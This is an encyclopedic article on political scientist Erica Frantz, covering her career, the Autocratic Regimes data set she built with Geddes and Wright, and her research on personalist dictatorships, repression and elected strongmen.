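# Erica Frantz: career and research on authoritarian regimes

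## Education, posts and collaborators

Erica Frantz is a political scientist at Michigan State University who studies how dictatorships gain, keep and lose power. She is known mainly for her work with Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright. Together they built the Autocratic Regimes data set, a prize-winning record of dictatorships from 1946 to 2010, and drew on it for their book *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). She has since written about elected strongmen and about how governments use the internet, social media and AI to control their citizens.

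### The basic terms

An autocracy is a system whose government did not take office through free and fair elections. Frantz uses "dictatorship" and "authoritarian regime" as synonyms. China under the Communist Party is the largest example. In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) count about a third of the world's countries as autocracies in 2010.

A regime is the group that rules a country, together with the basic rules by which it picks leaders and policies. It can outlast any one leader. In Argentina in 1981, members of the military junta removed its head, Roberto Viola, because he had opened talks with union leaders and put civilians in the cabinet, but the military regime survived. In Iran in 1979, the monarchy fell along with the shah, and another autocracy replaced it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz start from this distinction between leaders and regimes in *Autocratic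 Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. When an autocratic leader loses power, either someone from the same group takes over, a democracy follows, or a new group sets up a new autocracy. Only the second and third count as regime breakdown. A researcher who looks only for transitions to democracy will therefore treat Iran as one continuous dictatorship and miss the monarchy's collapse.

Repression is what a government does to punish its opponents or frighten them into silence. It ranges from killing and torture to quieter methods such as surveillance, short detentions and lawsuits. In a 2016 article listed on Panoramas' *Erica Frantz* page, Frantz gives the example of Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990 and repressed all of the country's political parties.

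Co-optation means keeping people loyal by giving them benefits, posts or a limited say. Brazil's military government created its own party, ARENA, in 1966, which gave friendly politicians a place inside the system. Frantz and Ezrow warn against reading too much into such parties, because rulers usually keep them weak. A party with seats in government may still have no voice in choosing the leader or handing out favours.

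Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of a democracy by its own elected government, and it does not always end in dictatorship. In Venezuela, for example, voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, and over the following years his government weakened the courts and other checks on its power. In the index of their 2018 book, Geddes and colleagues list Venezuela and Turkey under "authoritarianization", their word for an elected government turning a democracy into a dictatorship. They also list Peru, although democracy ended suddenly there, when President Alberto Fujimori shut down Congress in 1992.

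### Degrees and posts

According to her CV, last updated in May 2022, Frantz received a BA in political science and English with highest honors from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2000. She also studied at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in Santiago that year. She continued to work on Latin America, including in a later article with Geddes on the legacy of dictatorships for the region's democratic parties.

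Frantz received her PhD in 2008 from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she held a fellowship from 2002 to 2006 and another for her dissertation year. In 2007 she completed a course at Washington University in St. Louis on the "empirical implications of theoretical models", a programme that trains political scientists to derive testable predictions from formal theories. She was a visiting scholar at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2007 and 2008. The CV does not list her dissertation or its supervisor. Geddes was a professor in the same department, but Panzano's *Barbara Geddes, a Master of Comparative Politics* mentions Frantz only as a co-author, not as a student.

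Before she began teaching, Frantz worked from 2008 to 2011 as a political analyst at the Institute for Physical Sciences in McLean, Virginia. The Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics who write for the public, describes the institute as a government contractor in the Washington area on its profile page, *Erica Frantz*. Campus Compact's 2026 speaker page, also titled *Erica Frantz*, calls it a Washington think tank and says she worked on evidence-based foreign policy there. The two descriptions are compatible, since government contracts fund a good deal of policy research around Washington.

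In 2011 she became an assistant professor at Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts. Her staff page there, *Dr. Erica Frantz*, lists her as the department's honors coordinator and mentions a "collaborative and ongoing project coding autocratic regimes". That project was the data set presented in a 2014 article, which came out while she was still at Bridgewater.

Michigan State University hired Frantz as an assistant professor in 2015 and promoted her to associate professor in 2020. That same year, the College of Social Science gave her its Outstanding Teacher award, which the university says goes to a teacher with a sustained part in undergraduate education. Her courses have ranged from introductory American government to failed states and international law. From 2022 to 2024 she was also a Distinguished Visiting Professor in Germany. She taught an intensive course on authoritarian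 politics there in July 2022, according to the University of Tübingen's *Distinguished Visiting Professor Erica Frantz*.

Frantz's newest post is a research fellowship at the Charles F. Kettering Foundation, an American foundation concerned with democracy. Weir (2025) reported the appointment in June 2025 in *PLS Associate Professor Erica Frantz named Kettering Research Fellow*. The sociologist Andrew Whitehead and the political scientist Deva Woodly were also named fellows. The fellows write for the foundation's blog and appear in its podcast, videos and public events, so the post at least partly involves reaching people outside universities. Frantz's rank has not changed since 2020, and the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Erica Frantz*, a profile for the 2026 conference, still lists her as an associate professor.

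### Co-authors and the early books

Frantz usually writes with co-authors. She is the sole author of only one of her eight books, *Authoritarianism: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2018). She wrote fourteen of the nineteen journal articles on her 2022 CV with at least one of four people: Natasha Ezrow, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor.

Frantz's first collaborator was Ezrow, a political scientist who now publishes as Natasha Lindstaedt. They published two books together in 2011. *Dictators and Dictatorships* is a guide to authoritarian regimes and their leaders, while the 133-page *The Politics of Dictatorship* presents their own argument. They then wrote *Failed States and Institutional Decay* (2013), about instability and poverty in developing countries. Kendall-Taylor joined them for *Development and the State in the 21st Century* (2015) and the textbook *Democracies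 and Authoritarian Regimes* (2019).

Much of what Frantz wrote later starts from *The Politics of Dictatorship*. In it, Frantz and Ezrow treat politics in an autocracy as a struggle between the leader and the elite, the small set of people whose support the leader needs. Under military rule, the elite are usually the junta and other senior officers. Under a ruling party, they are its central committee or politburo. In a personalist regime, where power lies with the leader rather than with an army or a party, the elite are whoever the leader has picked.

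How dangerous the elite is to the leader depends on whether its members belong to a common organisation, which lets them act together, and whether they command troops. Officers have both advantages. Party bosses have an organisation but no troops, and a personalist leader's circle tends to have neither, with its members competing for favour. Military rulers should therefore be the easiest to remove and personalist rulers the hardest.

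The argument also applies to foreign policy. A leader's threat is believable if he would be punished for backing down, and in a dictatorship only an elite able to remove him can punish him. Other states should therefore take a military ruler's threats more seriously and give way sooner, and fewer of those disputes should escalate. Personalist rulers choose advisers too weak to overthrow them. These advisers are often less competent and afraid to deliver bad news, so the ruler misjudges his adversaries. He can also change policy abruptly more easily, because his advisers are unlikely to object.

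Frantz and Ezrow report that their statistical tests support these expectations, but acknowledge two weaknesses. Leaders and elites keep fighting over a regime's institutions, so it is hard to tell whether the institutions shaped the outcome or the other way round. The fighting also blurs the line between regime types. On the second problem, they argue that blurred categories should mostly hide real patterns, so the patterns that do appear are probably strong. This is reasonable if the classification errors are random. But if researchers are quicker to call a regime personalist when its leader has lasted a long time, their errors would help produce the result the theory predicts.

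After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Frantz discussed the war in a Niskanen Center interview, *Putin's War and Personalist Authoritarianism*. According to the introduction, she found that personalist regimes are more likely to start conflicts and suffer from misperceptions inside a closed inner circle.

Geddes gave the field the categories that the 2011 book uses. Born in 1944 and now professor emerita, she was the first woman to chair UCLA's political science department. As Panzano recounts, she proposed in a 1999 article that autocracies differ by whether an army, a party or a single leader is in control, and that they fall in different ways as a result. She argued that armies tend to split, while parties try to win over their critics. She also wrote *Paradigms and Sand Castles* (2003), an influential book on research method in which she asks scholars to publish their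 coding rules so others can check their work.

Wright teaches at Pennsylvania State University. With Geddes and Frantz he produced the data set, the book *How Dictatorships Work* and a 2015 article on oil and the survival of autocratic regimes. The three also wrote a 2016 article with George Derpanopoulos on whether coups are good for democracy. Other scholars challenged the oil and coup articles, and the CV lists a published reply for each. Frantz and Geddes also wrote the article on Latin American parties as a pair.

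In her work with Kendall-Taylor, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, Frantz turned towards readers outside the discipline. Some of their work is academic, such as "A Dictator's Toolkit" (2014), which examines how co-optation affects repression. Much of the rest is commentary for *Foreign Affairs*, *Foreign Policy* and the *Washington Post* on questions such as what happens when a dictator dies in office or who might follow Vladimir Putin. CNAS's author page, *Erica Frantz*, lists several of their pieces on Russia.

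This partnership also brought a shift of emphasis toward the danger that popular uprisings pose to dictators. In their 2011 book, Frantz and Ezrow had called other scholars' stress on such uprisings "somewhat misguided", because insiders remove far more dictators than crowds do. In 2014 Frantz and Kendall-Taylor published several short pieces with titles such as "Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt". These claims can both be true if insiders still remove most dictators while the share removed by crowds grows.

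Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright have worked together since at least 2016, when they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* about the spread of one-man rule. They have mainly studied personal power, first in dictatorships and later in democracies. Their work on democracies led to *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024). They also did the research on digital repression. In February 2025 they argued in *The Conversation* that aspiring strongmen consolidate personal power by firing civil servants and dismantling government departments.

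### Work for government

US government agencies have followed this research closely and funded some of it. The 2020 version of her CV (Frantz 2020) lists consulting work that the 2022 version omits. From 2010 to 2013 she consulted on a project led by Geddes and Wright, and funded by the National Science Foundation, on how politics inside dictatorships affects their stability and their conflicts with other states. From 2012 to 2015 she advised another of Wright's projects, which the Defense Department funded through Minerva, its social science programme. In 2013 and 2014 she consulted for a government-sponsored study of democratization in personalist dictatorships, a subject on which she and Kendall-Taylor published a journal article in 2017.

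Frantz briefed US government agencies more often once she was at Michigan State. In August 2015 she spoke at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, on how autocratic regimes survive and what that implied for Rwanda and Burundi. She returned a month later to discuss corruption in state institutions. In June 2016 she spoke about change from the top in autocracies to the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research and the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government. The council also co-hosted a July 2020 workshop where she spoke on "What Happens if Xi Dies?"

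The talks listed on Frantz's CV are evidence of demand for her work, but the CV does not show whether they changed any official's judgment. The demand extended beyond finished research. The US Agency for International Development, which handles foreign aid, gave $120,000 for a project in 2016 and 2017 on how countries leave authoritarian rule, which Frantz ran with Jeffrey Conroy-Krutz. She has also taught two one-day training courses for government staff, one on authoritarianism and one on the dynamics of political change.

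From 2016 to 2019 Frantz was a consultant to the Political Instability Task Force, a government-funded group of researchers who build statistical models to forecast upheaval abroad. For such models, someone has to classify each country's regime and decide when it began and ended. In January 2017 she gave the task force a talk on how to code regime types and how the coding affects models of political transition.

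## The Autocratic Regimes data set

Researchers need a list of past collapses to explain or forecast the collapse of dictatorships. Before this data set, scholars mostly used records kept for other purposes. Some counted the departures of individual leaders, while others looked for when a country's democracy score crossed a threshold. Neither method reliably detects when one autocracy replaces another, as in Iran in 1979. Geddes and colleagues found that such replacements make up about half of all regime changes since 1946.

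In the data set, about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime. More than half of those endings produced a new autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of the leadership changes led to democracy.

The gap in the records had already affected published findings. In 2000, Adam Przeworski and three co-authors concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. But they had measured unbroken periods of autocracy, which end only when a democracy begins. Geddes and colleagues point out that the finding shows only that crises do not make democratization more likely. A crisis could still bring down one dictatorship and lead to another.

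### How the coding works

The data set has one row for each country in each year. The authors first determine whether the country that year was a democracy, an autocracy or a colony, was under foreign occupation, was run by a provisional government preparing a transition to democracy, or had no central government. Years of anarchy therefore do not count as years of dictatorship.

In the data set, an autocracy usually begins when someone takes power without winning a reasonably fair, competitive election in which at least a tenth of the population, or roughly 40 percent of adult men, could vote. It can also begin when an elected government changes the rules or arrests its opponents so that later elections are no longer competitive. A country that holds competitive elections also counts as autocratic if its army bans a popular party or dictates policy in important areas.

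A regime ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office. If the army annuls the result, the regime continues. A regime also ends when force removes the government and a group with different rules replaces it, or when insiders change the rules so much that leaders come from a different group. The data set includes an exact date for each regime's beginning and end.

Coups are the hardest events to classify. If one general ousts another from the same inner circle, the data set records a change of leader. If officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta dominated by another, in a country where ethnicity is central to politics, it records a new regime, even though soldiers rule before and after. The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (Aksoy, Carter and Wright 2015) uses the data set to sort 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006. Only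 the leadership changed in 40, and the regime fell in the other 38.

For each collapse, the data set also records how the regime fell, how many people died and what replaced it. The means include a lost election, a coup, a popular uprising, an insurgency, a foreign invasion and a change of rules by regime insiders. The data set groups death tolls into four bands: none, 1 to 25, 26 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. The regime may be followed by a democracy, another autocracy or no functioning independent state.

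The data set codes a regime's collapse separately from what follows it, so researchers can compare how often different kinds of ending lead to democracy. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five forced endings did, compared with nearly three-quarters of endings through elections or rule changes made by regime insiders. Rulers who leave peacefully may govern countries where democracy had better prospects anyway, and Geddes and colleagues say they have not controlled for such differences.

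The last step is to sort regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. The main types are monarchies, the three types that Geddes proposed in 1999 (dominant-party, military and personalist), and mixtures of those three. Two smaller categories cover oligarchies such as South Africa before 1994, where most people could not vote, and countries where the army controls elected politicians behind the scenes.

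The military category includes only regimes in which other officers can restrain the ruler. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but he had shut most of the army out of decisions, so Frantz and her co-authors classify his regime as personalist. José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland, who built a rival data set, count any dictator who has ever been an officer as military, and so record more than twice as many years of military rule. Their definition is easier to apply and check, but it does not distinguish a general who answers to a junta from one who jails its members.

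The finer distinction requires judgment. Geddes and colleagues tried to limit it by asking their coders only factual questions, such as who ran the security apparatus or whether the dictator had killed or imprisoned other officers, and interpreting the answers themselves. They also posted a narrative for each regime's beginning and end, explaining why they chose one event over another. A critic can therefore dispute a date without having to reconstruct how they reached it.

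Rulers' fates differ greatly by regime type. After losing power, 69 percent of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

### Coverage, award and updates

The 2014 release covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, or 4,587 country-years, in countries that had more than a million people in 2009. It won the 2015 Lijphart/Przeworski/Verba Data Set Award, according to Frantz's data page, *Ruling Party Personalism Data Set*.

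The authors have since extended the coding for their own research, to 2015 for an article on coups and later to 2017, but the public version does not seem to include these additions. Frantz's page still describes the data as covering 1946 to 2010. The Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, in its catalogue entry for QoG's *Autocratic Regime Data*, dates the last update from the source to June 2014 and the end of the coding to 31 December 2010. The public files therefore show the regimes that fell in the Arab Spring, weeks or months after that date, as still in power.

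### Egypt and Kyrgyzstan

Egypt had one regime from 1952, when army officers overthrew the monarchy, until 2011. Its four leaders were Muhammad Naguib, Gamal Abdel Nasser, Anwar Sadat and Hosni Mubarak. Islamist extremists assassinated Sadat in 1981, hoping to bring down the secular order. But Mubarak, another officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner circle, took over at once, and the same group kept governing by the same rules.

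A researcher who counts only changes of leader would see breaks in Egypt in 1954, 1970 and 1981, and would conclude that its autocracy was much more fragile than it was. A researcher who looks only for democratization would overstate its durability, because Egypt had no democratic government between the monarchy and the election of Mohamed Morsi in 2012. The king, the officers' regime and the junta that followed Mubarak would all count as one long dictatorship.

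Kyrgyzstan had two regimes, from 1991 to 2005 and from 2005 to 2010. Askar Akayev, president since independence, led the first. Opposition candidates won only six of 75 seats in the parliamentary elections of February and March 2005, according to the University of Central Arkansas's political chronology *53. Kyrgyzstan (1991-present)*. Protesters then drove Akayev out, and Kurmanbek Bakiyev held power until another uprising removed him in 2010.

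Counting leaders works well for Kyrgyzstan, because each regime had one leader and ended when he fell. Searching for democratization fails again, because it counts the Akayev and Bakiyev regimes as one. The decision to separate them is less obvious than in Iran's case, because Bakiyev had been Akayev's prime minister until May 2002, and under the coding rules a successor from the same inner circle counts only as a change of leader. But by 2005 Bakiyev had been outside that circle for almost three years, and he came to power in opposition to it.

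The same errors appear across the whole data set. Leaders last about seven years on average before being ousted. The median regime lasts 14 years, while the median unbroken stretch of autocracy lasts 28 years by Polity, a widely used democracy score, and 23 by the classification of Cheibub and his co-authors. The errors are also larger for some types of regime than for others. Party regimes and monarchies last about as long as a typical stretch of autocracy, but the median military or personalist regime lasts only eight years. A researcher who counts only democratizations therefore mainly misses the collapses of military and personalist regimes in poorer countries.

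Geddes and colleagues used these records to estimate how likely the Arab Spring was to lead to democracy. Based on transitions since 1990, they put the chance at 67 percent after the fall of a dominant-party regime, as in Tunisia and Egypt, and at 50 percent after the fall of a personalist one, as in Libya and Yemen. They warned that violence would lower the odds. Egypt's army removed Morsi in 2013, a year after his election, but a single case is not enough to tell whether the 67 percent estimate was wrong.

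### Coups and democracy

In their 2016 article with Derpanopoulos, the three authors used an extended version of the data to test the idea, then common among scholars, that a coup against a dictator can lead to democracy. Niger seemed to be an example. Soldiers overthrew President Mamadou Tandja in February 2010, after he had dissolved parliament and prolonged his own term, and elections followed within about a year.

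The study covers 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015. It excludes coups against democracies, because a quick return to democracy after such a coup only restores what the country had before. Of the successful coups before 1990, 14 percent led to democracy within two years and 56 percent to a new dictatorship. From 1990 on, the share leading to democracy rose to 40 percent, but half still led to a new dictatorship. These figures show more regime change than the count by Aksoy and colleagues, probably because that count includes only changes made by the coup itself.

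Raw shares like these could mislead, because military regimes have more coups than others and are also more likely to democratize for other reasons. The authors therefore compared years within the same regime, contrasting those that had a coup in that year or the previous two with the rest. This removes the effect of every fixed difference between regimes, including whether the army was in charge. They also controlled for the calendar year and for how long the regime had lasted and its leader had been in power.

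By this estimate, a successful coup raised the yearly chance of a new autocracy by 19 percentage points during the Cold War and 27 points afterwards. Successful coups had no link with democratization during the Cold War and a positive but not statistically significant one afterwards. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne had earlier found that coups promote democracy. When Frantz and her co-authors reran that analysis, the effect disappeared once they took military rule into account.

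They also compared a yearly index of repression for the year before and the year after each coup, and found that repression rose after coups that set up new dictatorships. In a second, weaker test, they counted civilians killed by the state or its supporters in the twelve months before and after 49 coups and coup attempts since 1990. Deaths fell after only one of the 49, but the typical change was zero for most types of coup, and they did not claim a statistically significant increase.

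Michael Miller challenged the result on democratization later that year. A within-regime estimate compares years soon after a coup with other years under the same regime. A junta that seizes power and leaves within two years adds nothing to the estimate, because all of its years come soon after a coup. The data set treats the soldiers who replaced Tandja in Niger as a separate autocracy of this kind. Miller argued that the method therefore discards many of the cases in which a coup led to democracy. When he instead compared years within the same country, coups after the Cold War were associated with democratization.

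In their 2017 reply, the authors pointed out that they had reported the same country-level result in their original appendix. They agreed that the method drops short-lived regimes and listed sixteen of them, eight of which became democracies. But several of those eight had begun with a coup against an elected government. That left four in which democracy followed a recent coup against a dictatorship: Egypt after 2011, Guinea-Bissau after 2002, Haiti after 1988 and Niger after 2010.

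Both methods show that coups tend to bring new dictatorships. Whether coups since 1990 have also helped democracy depends largely on how one treats four cases, and Miller reasonably argues that a method that cannot detect quick transitions is poorly suited to studying them. The authors conceded that less than thirty years of data include only a handful of relevant coups and that new ones could change their conclusions.

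### Wilson's objection to fixed types

The coup article depends mainly on the dates in the data set. The regime types, which many other researchers use, drew a broader criticism. Wilson (2014), in *A Discreet Critique of Discrete Regime Type Data*, compared three classifications: those of Cheibub and his co-authors, of Axel Hadenius and Jan Teorell, and of Geddes. For the Geddes classification, he used Wright's 2008 update, the forerunner of the 2014 release.

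The three data sets classify Nicaragua under the Somoza family very differently because each measures something different. Geddes treats the whole period as personalist. The Cheibub data code the country as military, then civilian, then military again, as power passed from a father who had commanded the National Guard to a son without a military career and then to a son with one. Hadenius and Teorell, whose data begin in 1972, classify it as a limited multiparty system because opposition parties existed.

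From 1958 to 1974, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives took turns in the presidency and divided the seats in Congress equally, regardless of how people voted. Scholars still disagree about whether that was a democracy, but a yes-or-no code cannot show that the case is disputed. All three classifications also show an unchanging military regime in Brazil, although the generals suspended Congress and imposed censorship in 1968 and began to relax their control in 1974.

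To see whether this affects results, Wilson reran Hanne Fjelde's study of which autocracies are most prone to civil war, changing only the classification. The risks he predicted with the Cheibub data and with the Hadenius and Teorell data had a correlation of 0.94. Those from the Geddes and Wright data correlated with the other two at only 0.74 and 0.60. Dropping just five influential observations from the Geddes and Wright model made military regimes statistically different from party regimes. Differences in coverage may explain part of the divergence, since that model used 2,814 country-years and the others used 4,341 and 5,845.

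Wilson put most of the blame on researchers who swap one data set for another as if they measured the same thing, and did not conclude that the coders had done poor work. He advised researchers to choose the data set that fits their theory or to use a direct measure of the institution they care about, such as a legislature.

The 2014 release had already addressed one of his complaints. In the older data, a country that had become democratic did not return to the list if an elected leader turned authoritarian. The new starting rules cover that case. But each regime still had a single type throughout. Geddes and colleagues acknowledged that they were dividing a continuum, and that Egypt and Tunisia were both close to the line between party and personalist rule.

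An older version of Frantz's page, *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, describes their later files for *How Dictatorships Work* as adding characteristics that vary over time, including a measure of personalism. With yearly scores, researchers can track a ruler's gradual escape from his party's control instead of giving the regime a single label. In a 2021 article, Wright himself challenged the practice of sorting autocracies into categories.

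Yearly personalism scores help with only part of the Brazilian problem. They can show a president gaining power over his fellow generals, but someone studying censorship or the closing of Congress needs a separate measure. The scores do not help with Colombia, because they cover only countries already classed as autocracies.

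## The books on dictators and personal power

*How Dictatorships Work*, the book behind the yearly personalism scores, is mainly about why some dictators escape the control of the people who helped them to power while others have to keep consulting them. Frantz later studied the same question in elected leaders.

### The argument of *How Dictatorships Work*

Geddes and colleagues begin before the dictatorship exists, with the "seizure group", meaning the people who oust the old government and their organised supporters. After a coup, this group is the plotters and the part of the army that supports them, and when an elected party turns authoritarian, it is the party.

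They expect this group to shape what follows because the ruler draws his inner circle from it, and because people under pressure fall back on routines they know. Many plotters plan little beyond the takeover. After the 2008 coup in Mauritania, for example, the officers do not seem to have thought through who would sit on the new ruling council. Armies in this position usually hand power to their highest-ranked officer.

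Frantz and Ezrow had acknowledged in 2011 that rulers remake institutions, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Starting with the seizure group also helps with this problem, because a dictator cannot have caused traits that his allies had before he took office. The solution is only partial, since a deeply divided country may produce both a divided army and a fragile regime.

In the book's fourth chapter, *Power Concentration*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) explain the bargaining that comes next within the inner circle. Its members all want the regime to survive, but they compete for power and resources. The dictator wants more power because it makes him safer, and his colleagues want to keep a say. No independent court can enforce a deal between them, so each side depends on threats and promises that the other believes.

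Frantz and Ezrow had already stressed how easily officers can threaten a dictator. Geddes and colleagues add that officers must be able to promise support if he consults them, which takes discipline. A general whose juniors ignore orders cannot stop a captain from launching a coup, so the dictator gains little by listening to the general.

Turkey had a disciplined army in 1980. The high command planned the coup together and ruled through a council of service chiefs, and officers later organised the return to civilian government. Zambia's ruling party was much weaker against its leader, Kenneth Kaunda. Kaunda personally chose the party's executive committee until 1967. The first internal elections then split the committee along ethnic and regional lines, and he took control of it again. Its members could not restrain him because they owed him their seats.

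The book explains personal rule mainly by how cohesive the leader's group was before it took power, and much less by whether he is unusually ruthless or ambitious. A united group can bargain as one and demand concessions in return for its support. If the group is divided, the leader can deal with each faction separately, win the support he needs and drop the other factions.

The same differences affect how regimes end. Officers can return to their barracks with their careers intact, and an established party can hope to compete in elections. A personalist ruler is more likely to face exile, prison or death, and his circle has less to fall back on, so both have more reason to fight. Personalist regimes more often collapse violently and less often give way to democracy. Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, a summary of a 2016 article by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, cites the Democratic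 Republic of Congo, where a new dictatorship followed Mobutu, and Somalia, where the state failed after Siad Barre.

The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse reviewed the book for *Foreign Affairs*, and her review also appears in Majalla as *Paths to Power*. She reports that 45 percent of the regimes began with a coup, while about a third ended with a coup and about a quarter with an election. Many of the coups grew out of officers' own grievances, such as being denied promotion because of their ethnicity, and few defended the interests of the rich.

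Frantz stresses most that autocracies run through a dominant party last twice as long as other autocracies. Once jobs, schooling and travel depend on party membership, most people have a reason to stay loyal or at least quiet. The party also helps the ruler watch his officials, because low turnout in a local election exposes a party boss who cannot mobilise people. But the comparison does not show that founding a party would double a regime's life, because rulers who are already secure may find it easier to build one.

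Grzymala-Busse mainly criticizes the book for missing the slow erosion of democracy from within. Its data end in 2010, just as that erosion was speeding up, and its sharp line between democracy and autocracy leaves no place for hybrid regimes, where elections are real but tilted towards the government. The authors count Ghana, for example, as a dictatorship until the opposition won in 2000, although many scholars date its democracy from 1992. She also finds too little on China, whose Communist Party survived by adapting while other communist parties fell.

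She is less persuasive when she says the authors dismiss studies based on local expertise. In their introduction they call that expertise impressive and complain of a shortage of comparative work, and their case histories rely heavily on country specialists.

### The personalism index

The index measures how far a dictator has gained power at the expense of his inner circle. Four of its eight yearly indicators concern the armed forces and police:

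- whether the dictator personally controls the security apparatus;
- whether he has created an armed force loyal to himself;
- whether he promotes officers for loyalty;
- whether he purges officers without a proper trial.

The other four concern the party and the government:

- whether he chooses the members of the party's executive committee;
- whether that committee merely approves his decisions;
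- whether he controls appointments to high office;
- whether he founded the ruling party himself.

The authors combine the answers with an item response model, a method also used to score school tests. A test question that separates strong pupils from weak ones counts for more than one that nearly everybody gets right. Similarly, an indicator that clearly separates personalist rulers from others has more influence on the score. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more personal power. The scale has no natural unit, so a score of 0.8 does not mean twice as much power as 0.4.

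The model assumes that each indicator carries the same information everywhere, which is doubtful. A private militia may greatly strengthen a ruler who faces a strong army, but make little difference to one whose army could never have threatened him.

In *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, Song and Wright use a measure of personalism to trace the rule of Kim Il-sung, who led North Korea from 1948 to 1994. He started with a divided regime whose factions had more than one foreign backer. He increased his personal power first by taking power from the military and then by curbing the independence of the Korean Workers' Party. Few dictatorships are both so personalised and so long-lasting.

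North Korea also shows that a regime can have both a ruling party and a personalist leader. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright analysed dozens of features of dictatorships and found three separate dimensions: party dominance, military rule and personalism. A regime can therefore score high on more than one. Wright also found that existing classifications lacked the yearly information on personalism.

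The published scores stop in 2010, so they do not cover Xi Jinping, who became China's leader in 2012. Frantz and two co-authors asked in a 2018 headline whether Xi had just become China's strongman, and answered "Not quite". By February 2026 she saw solid evidence that his personal power had grown. In *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat*, an episode of the podcast *Democracy Paradox*, she told Kempf (2026) that the disappearance of Chinese generals fits the pattern.

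By 2010, the share of dictatorships that were personalist had nearly doubled to 40 percent, according to an article by Frantz and her co-authors excerpted by CNAS (2021). They expected the share to have kept rising since then and named Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Nicaragua under Daniel Ortega as newer cases.

The trend's effect on the survival of these regimes is less clear. Grundholm (2020) notes in *Taking it personal?* that earlier research had linked personalisation to fewer coups, but that its overall effect on stability remained uncertain. A ruler who has protected himself from his generals may still be vulnerable to a rebellion.

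### Personal power and repression

A ruler whom nobody can restrain should also find it easier to repress the population. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor, Wright and Xu Xu tested this in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2020. Using the graded scores of how much power a ruler holds, they found that as power becomes more concentrated, repression increases and respect for human rights falls. They concluded that repression in dictatorships is likely to spread if personalism keeps rising.

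The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but more evidence is needed to show that personalisation causes repression. A ruler who fears a revolt may purge his generals and jail protesters in the same year because of the same threat. The measures of personalism and repression also overlap, since a dictator who controls the secret police and imprisons officers scores higher on personalism and is already using coercion. Human rights scores usually rely on reports of killing, torture and imprisonment, so they can miss a government that harasses its critics with lawsuits.

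### Frantz's book for general readers

Frantz discusses those quieter methods in *Authoritarianism: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2018). The book is part of an Oxford University Press series written entirely as questions and short answers. Its questions start with what an authoritarian regime is and go on to how such regimes take power, survive and fall.

Her main claim is that dictatorship has changed since the Cold War. More autocracies now hold elections and allow several parties, more begin when an elected leader dismantles a democracy, and more end up under one person's control. The book also describes signs of growing personal power that readers can spot in the news, including a shrinking inner circle, relatives and loyalists in important posts, and new security services.

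Frantz argues that repression has changed too, with today's dictatorships relying more on quieter methods that attract less attention at home and abroad. She calls these methods low-intensity repression. In Singapore, for example, ruling-party politicians won defamation suits that helped bankrupt the opposition leader J. B. Jeyaretnam. She calls open violence high-intensity repression, as when Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way had earlier drawn a similar line between high- and low-intensity coercion.

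Her earlier research with Kendall-Taylor complicates that picture. In "A Dictator's Toolkit" (2014), they found that dictators who co-opt opponents through parties and a legislature censor less but torture and imprison more. Bringing rivals into the system shows the ruler who they are, so he has less need to silence everyone and more reason to target particular people. A dictatorship with elections and a parliament may therefore seem milder to most citizens while treating some opponents brutally.

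The book draws on existing research and presents no new data. Though shorter than *How Dictatorships Work*, which is mostly about the struggle among insiders, it covers in more detail how a regime deals with everyone else.

### Personalist parties in democracies

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright began the work behind *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* in 2016. Frantz told Kempf that they had noticed in their data that takeovers by elected leaders were becoming more frequent than coups, and that these takeovers increasingly led to personalist dictatorship. The book, published in 2024, also answers part of Grzymala-Busse's criticism, because it deals directly with democracies that decay from within.

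In *Personalist ruling parties in democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021) define a personalist party as one that exists to further its leader's career and in which the leader has more control than the other senior figures. Frantz's standard example is Nuevas Ideas in El Salvador, which Nayib Bukele created to run for president. She considers the country to have been authoritarian since 2024 because the state harassed the opposition and Bukele used public resources to campaign, even though he would have won a fair election.

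The measure covers the parties of democratically elected leaders from 1991 to 2020. The clearest sign is that the leader founded the party. Other signs are that the leader controls nominations, personally funds the party, or has few local branches to answer to. Unlike the index for dictators, the measure leaves out the security forces, because elected leaders differ much less in how they control their armies.

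The researchers score each party before its leader takes office to avoid a problem they see in research on populism. Experts often call a leader populist only after the leader has begun to damage democracy, a pattern the book traces in media references to Erdoğan. A label applied that late cannot help explain the damage. Frantz also points out that a leader with a personalist party is not necessarily a populist. Macky Sall, Senegal's president until 2024, ran a personalist party and tried to weaken the limits on his power, but he was close to an anti-populist.

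In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright argue that personalist parties have neither the incentive nor the capacity to stop a leader from expanding executive power, because their politicians owe their careers to the leader and have no organisation of their own. Leaders with such parties should therefore succeed more often in weakening courts and legislatures. These attacks deepen polarisation and weaken the commitment of the leader's supporters to democratic norms, which raises the risk that democracy fails.

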